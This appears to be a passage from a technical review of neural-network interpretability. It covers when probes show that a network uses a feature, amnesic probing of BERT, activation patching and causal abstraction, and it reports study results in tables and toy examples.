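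They estimated the length of each rule by training networks on images with everything except one clue shuffled, then measuring the area between the learning curve and the final loss, as in the simple estimate of epiplexity. They tested which clue an ordinary network relied on by shuffling one clue at a time in the test images and measuring the drop in accuracy. The switch occurred at the smallest training set size at which shuffling the new clue lowered accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

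Across all configurations, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The points were also close to the line where the two sizes are equal, which matters because the correlation could be high even if every prediction were wrong by the same factor. As expected, a noisier colour clue made the network switch to shape sooner, and a larger set of watermarks made it switch from shape to watermarks later.

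More data therefore helped at first, when it moved the network from relying on colour to relying on shape, but hurt later, when it moved the network from shape to watermarks. In the watermark experiments, the network relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes keep a network using the more robust rule.

The theory predicts a sudden switch, but real networks changed gradually and used both clues near the crossover. Marty and colleagues considered only rules that use separate clues, and they note that features in real tasks often overlap. The prediction also requires learning curves from the same kind of network, trained on each clue alone until its loss levels off. For a clue that is hard to learn, this training may take more data than the network needs to switch. For most natural datasets, nobody can produce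 images in which only one feature varies.

### Readable features that the task never needed

Both of these studies deal with features that help predict the label, but networks may also represent features that do not. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a grammatical property never varied. In one version, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. They trained other networks on the same number of ordinary examples, then used a probe with one hidden layer to read the property from both sets of networks.

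These are the probe accuracies for a recurrent network that averages its vectors over a sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Pre-trained word vectors, property varies | Pre-trained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, property varies | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject singular or plural | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
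| Object singular or plural | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Whether the property varied in training made almost no difference to how well a probe could read it. The starting word vectors mattered much more, especially for tense. Someone who probed only the network with pre-trained vectors might have concluded that it had learned to track tense for this task, when most of the readable information probably came from the vectors' earlier training.

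Some sentences in the past-tense data may have been in the present, because Ravichander and colleagues labelled tense with automatic rules that agreed with an existing benchmark in 89% of cases. A second experiment avoids this problem. Each input was a pair of strings, and the network had to decide whether they began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it much better than chance. Smaller networks represented the c less well, which fits the idea that a network with spare capacity need not discard irrelevant information.

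These experiments show that a feature can be readable even if it was never useful, but not that the networks didn't use it. A network trained only on past-tense sentences has had no chance to learn that tense is irrelevant, so its answers might change when it is first given a present-tense sentence. Measuring whether a network uses a feature requires intervening on the trained network.

### Removing a feature from BERT

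In Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, the intervention is to remove a feature from a layer. If the network uses the feature, its predictions should get worse. The method has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature from the layer's activation vectors.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses. For a single direction w of length 1, each vector T becomes T′ = T − (w·T)w, so its component along w is zero.
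3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and repeat until it does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

Removing any part of a vector can lower accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They applied the method to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the correct word. BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

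| Feature | Linear probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
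| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A linear probe could read phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. This is the clearest evidence in the study that BERT's final step does not use everything a probe can read. When BERT predicted hidden words, its training task, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for the start of a phrase and 1.5 points for the end. Random removal lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points, so BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly in that setting.

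At the other extreme, removing grammatical relations left only 30 of the layer's 768 dimensions. Removing random directions instead did almost as much damage, so this experiment is weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. The evidence for parts of speech is stronger, because removing random directions did much less damage than removing part-of-speech information.

When Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech from BERT's representations and had it predict hidden words, its accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. English has few determiners, so knowing that the hidden word is a determiner narrows the choice far more than knowing that it is a noun. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

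Elazar and colleagues also reported that probe accuracy did not correlate with a feature's importance. The rank correlation was about 0.09, but they used raw accuracy, whose baseline varies between features. A probe that always chooses the most common label scores 86% on named entities and 11% on grammatical relations. If we use the gain over this baseline instead, the published figures give a rank correlation of 0.77 with the loss of word accuracy. Subtracting the damage from random removal lowers the correlation to about 0.5. The phrase boundaries show that readability does not guarantee use, but six features are too few to establish whether the two are related.

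### What else does removal damage?

Removing one feature can remove others that correlate with it. Suppose a network uses feature W, and feature Z has the same value as W for 90% of inputs. One of the network's layers represents W but has no separate representation of Z. A probe can predict Z with 90% accuracy by reading W, so removing the probe's direction removes W. The network's output then gets worse, even though the network never used Z.

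Elazar and colleagues checked for this by adding the correct labels of the removed feature to the layer and retraining the output step. If accuracy recovers, the missing feature can explain the damage. Accuracy reached 97.3% for broad parts of speech and 92.7% for detailed ones, but only 73.8% for grammatical relations. The same procedure without the removal raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, to about 97% or 98%, so even the recovery for detailed parts of speech was incomplete. They accept that removing grammatical relations must also have removed unrelated features.

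The check can reveal collateral damage, but even full recovery would not rule it out. In the example with W and Z, the retrained output step could restore most of the lost accuracy by using the labels of Z as a substitute for W.

Removal may also be incomplete, because this method removes only what linear classifiers can find. This matters little at the last layer if only a linear output step follows, but after earlier layers, nonlinear layers may recover what the classifiers missed. Elazar and colleagues saw this in BERT, in the version where the words were not masked. When they removed broad parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probe accuracy in later layers was only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. So the network may still be using a feature even if removing it from an early layer has no effect on the output.

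Both problems apply to interventions in general. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work by Canby and colleagues, who hold that an intervention should be complete, changing the whole target feature, and selective, leaving other features alone. These goals can conflict, because removing more directions is more likely to remove the whole feature but also more likely to remove other information.

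### When probing and patching disagree

An alternative to removing a feature is *patching*, in which researchers copy some of the activations from a network's run on one input into its run on another. If the output changes, the copied activations influence it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares patching with probing in vision transformers that count objects. These networks divide an image into small regions and keep a vector, called a token, for each one. In the middle layers, patching the tokens for the objects changed the network's answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those tokens, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

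A simple example shows how the finding about the middle layers can arise. Suppose each of ten tokens is 1 if there is an object in its part of the image and 0 if there isn't, both values are equally likely, and the network adds the tokens up. The count has 2.7 bits of entropy, but a single token has only about 0.08 bits of mutual information with it. Yet changing any token from 0 to 1 raises the count by one. A component can therefore be essential to computing an answer while containing very little information about it. This limitation applies to mutual information as well as V-information, so a stronger decoder for a single token would not help, though reading all ten tokens together would.

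*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a network that solves Sudoku puzzles, mazes and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 while updating two internal states. Linear probes could read many task variables, such as the constraints of a puzzle, from both states. Removing the directions found by the probes had only weak effects, or effects similar to those of removing random directions. Replacing a whole state had a much larger effect, which is unsurprising because it changes everything in that state at once. The comparison with random directions is more informative, but it does not prove that the network ignores the variables. The network may store them in several places or in a nonlinear form that survives the removal.

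In other cases, the readable information does influence the output. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave language models sequences from hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and determines how likely each symbol is. The best predictor tracks a *belief*, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Linear probes could read this belief from the language models' activations, and patching the part of the activations used by the probes steered the language models' predictions.

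The same study also tested simpler statistics. Probes could easily read a prediction based only on the latest symbol, even when predicting the sequence well required a belief about the hidden state. In those cases, the interventions suggested that the model relied on a richer summary of earlier symbols. A model can therefore contain several readable summaries of its input and make little use of some of them.

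Neuroscientists have met the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes work by Grootswagers and colleagues, who could decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system but found that only some of these signals predicted how people categorized it. Testing whether signals predict behaviour helps narrow down which signals the brain may use, although the evidence is still correlational.

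### Causal tests also need a restricted decoder

Interventions can test whether a network uses a feature, which probes cannot, but they raise the same problem of choosing a decoder. To change a feature inside a layer, researchers have to know which part of the activations represents it. In *causal abstraction*, the researcher specifies this explicitly by proposing an algorithm that the network might implement and an *alignment map*, which translates the layer's activations into the algorithm's variables. To test the proposal, the researcher translates the activations for two inputs, replaces a variable's value in one with its value from the other, and translates the result back into activations. The proposed algorithm passes if the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

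*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that this test loses its meaning if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Suppose a network recognizes lions, and the proposed algorithm checks for a mane and answers "lion" if it finds one. We take a photograph without a mane and insert the value "mane present" from another photograph. The map must then produce an activation vector for a combination that may not match any real photograph. An unrestricted map can output a vector that the network already classifies as a lion, so the network gives the predicted answer even if it has never represented manes. The map has carried out the algorithm itself, much as an unrestricted probe can compute a feature that the network did not.

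The paper reports evidence that such alignment may be possible even when a network cannot perform the task. Linear maps, however, came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained network, and their success roughly followed the network's performance during training. Linear maps were therefore more informative in that experiment, but this does not show that networks always represent variables linearly.

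Even with a linear map, patching can make a network appear to use a feature that it does not use. Suppose the first coordinate of a layer is 1 or −1 depending on a feature, but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate is 0 for every ordinary input, but later layers add its value to the output. We now patch only the diagonal direction, which weights the two coordinates equally. Copying its value from an input at (1, 0) to one at (−1, 0) produces (0, 1), which raises the output by 1. Copying in the opposite direction produces (0, −1), which lowers the output by 1. The output follows the feature perfectly under patching, although the network never uses the feature on ordinary inputs. Patching the first coordinate alone would not change the output.

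*Parasite Features* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which linear maps can link causally unrelated features and so imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. It also finds such cases in experiments, including one in which a more flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Barez and colleagues raise the related concern that steering a network by adding a vector to its activations may alter several features at once or work through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Successful steering is therefore evidence of causal influence, but it does not explain how the network normally produces the behaviour.

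Restricting the map can also mislead. If a network represents a variable nonlinearly, a linear map may find a false match or no match, so *Parasite Features* recommends trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail. A useful control would be to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes that causal abstraction methods sometimes do better than chance on random networks, so only the improvement over that baseline can count as evidence of what training added.
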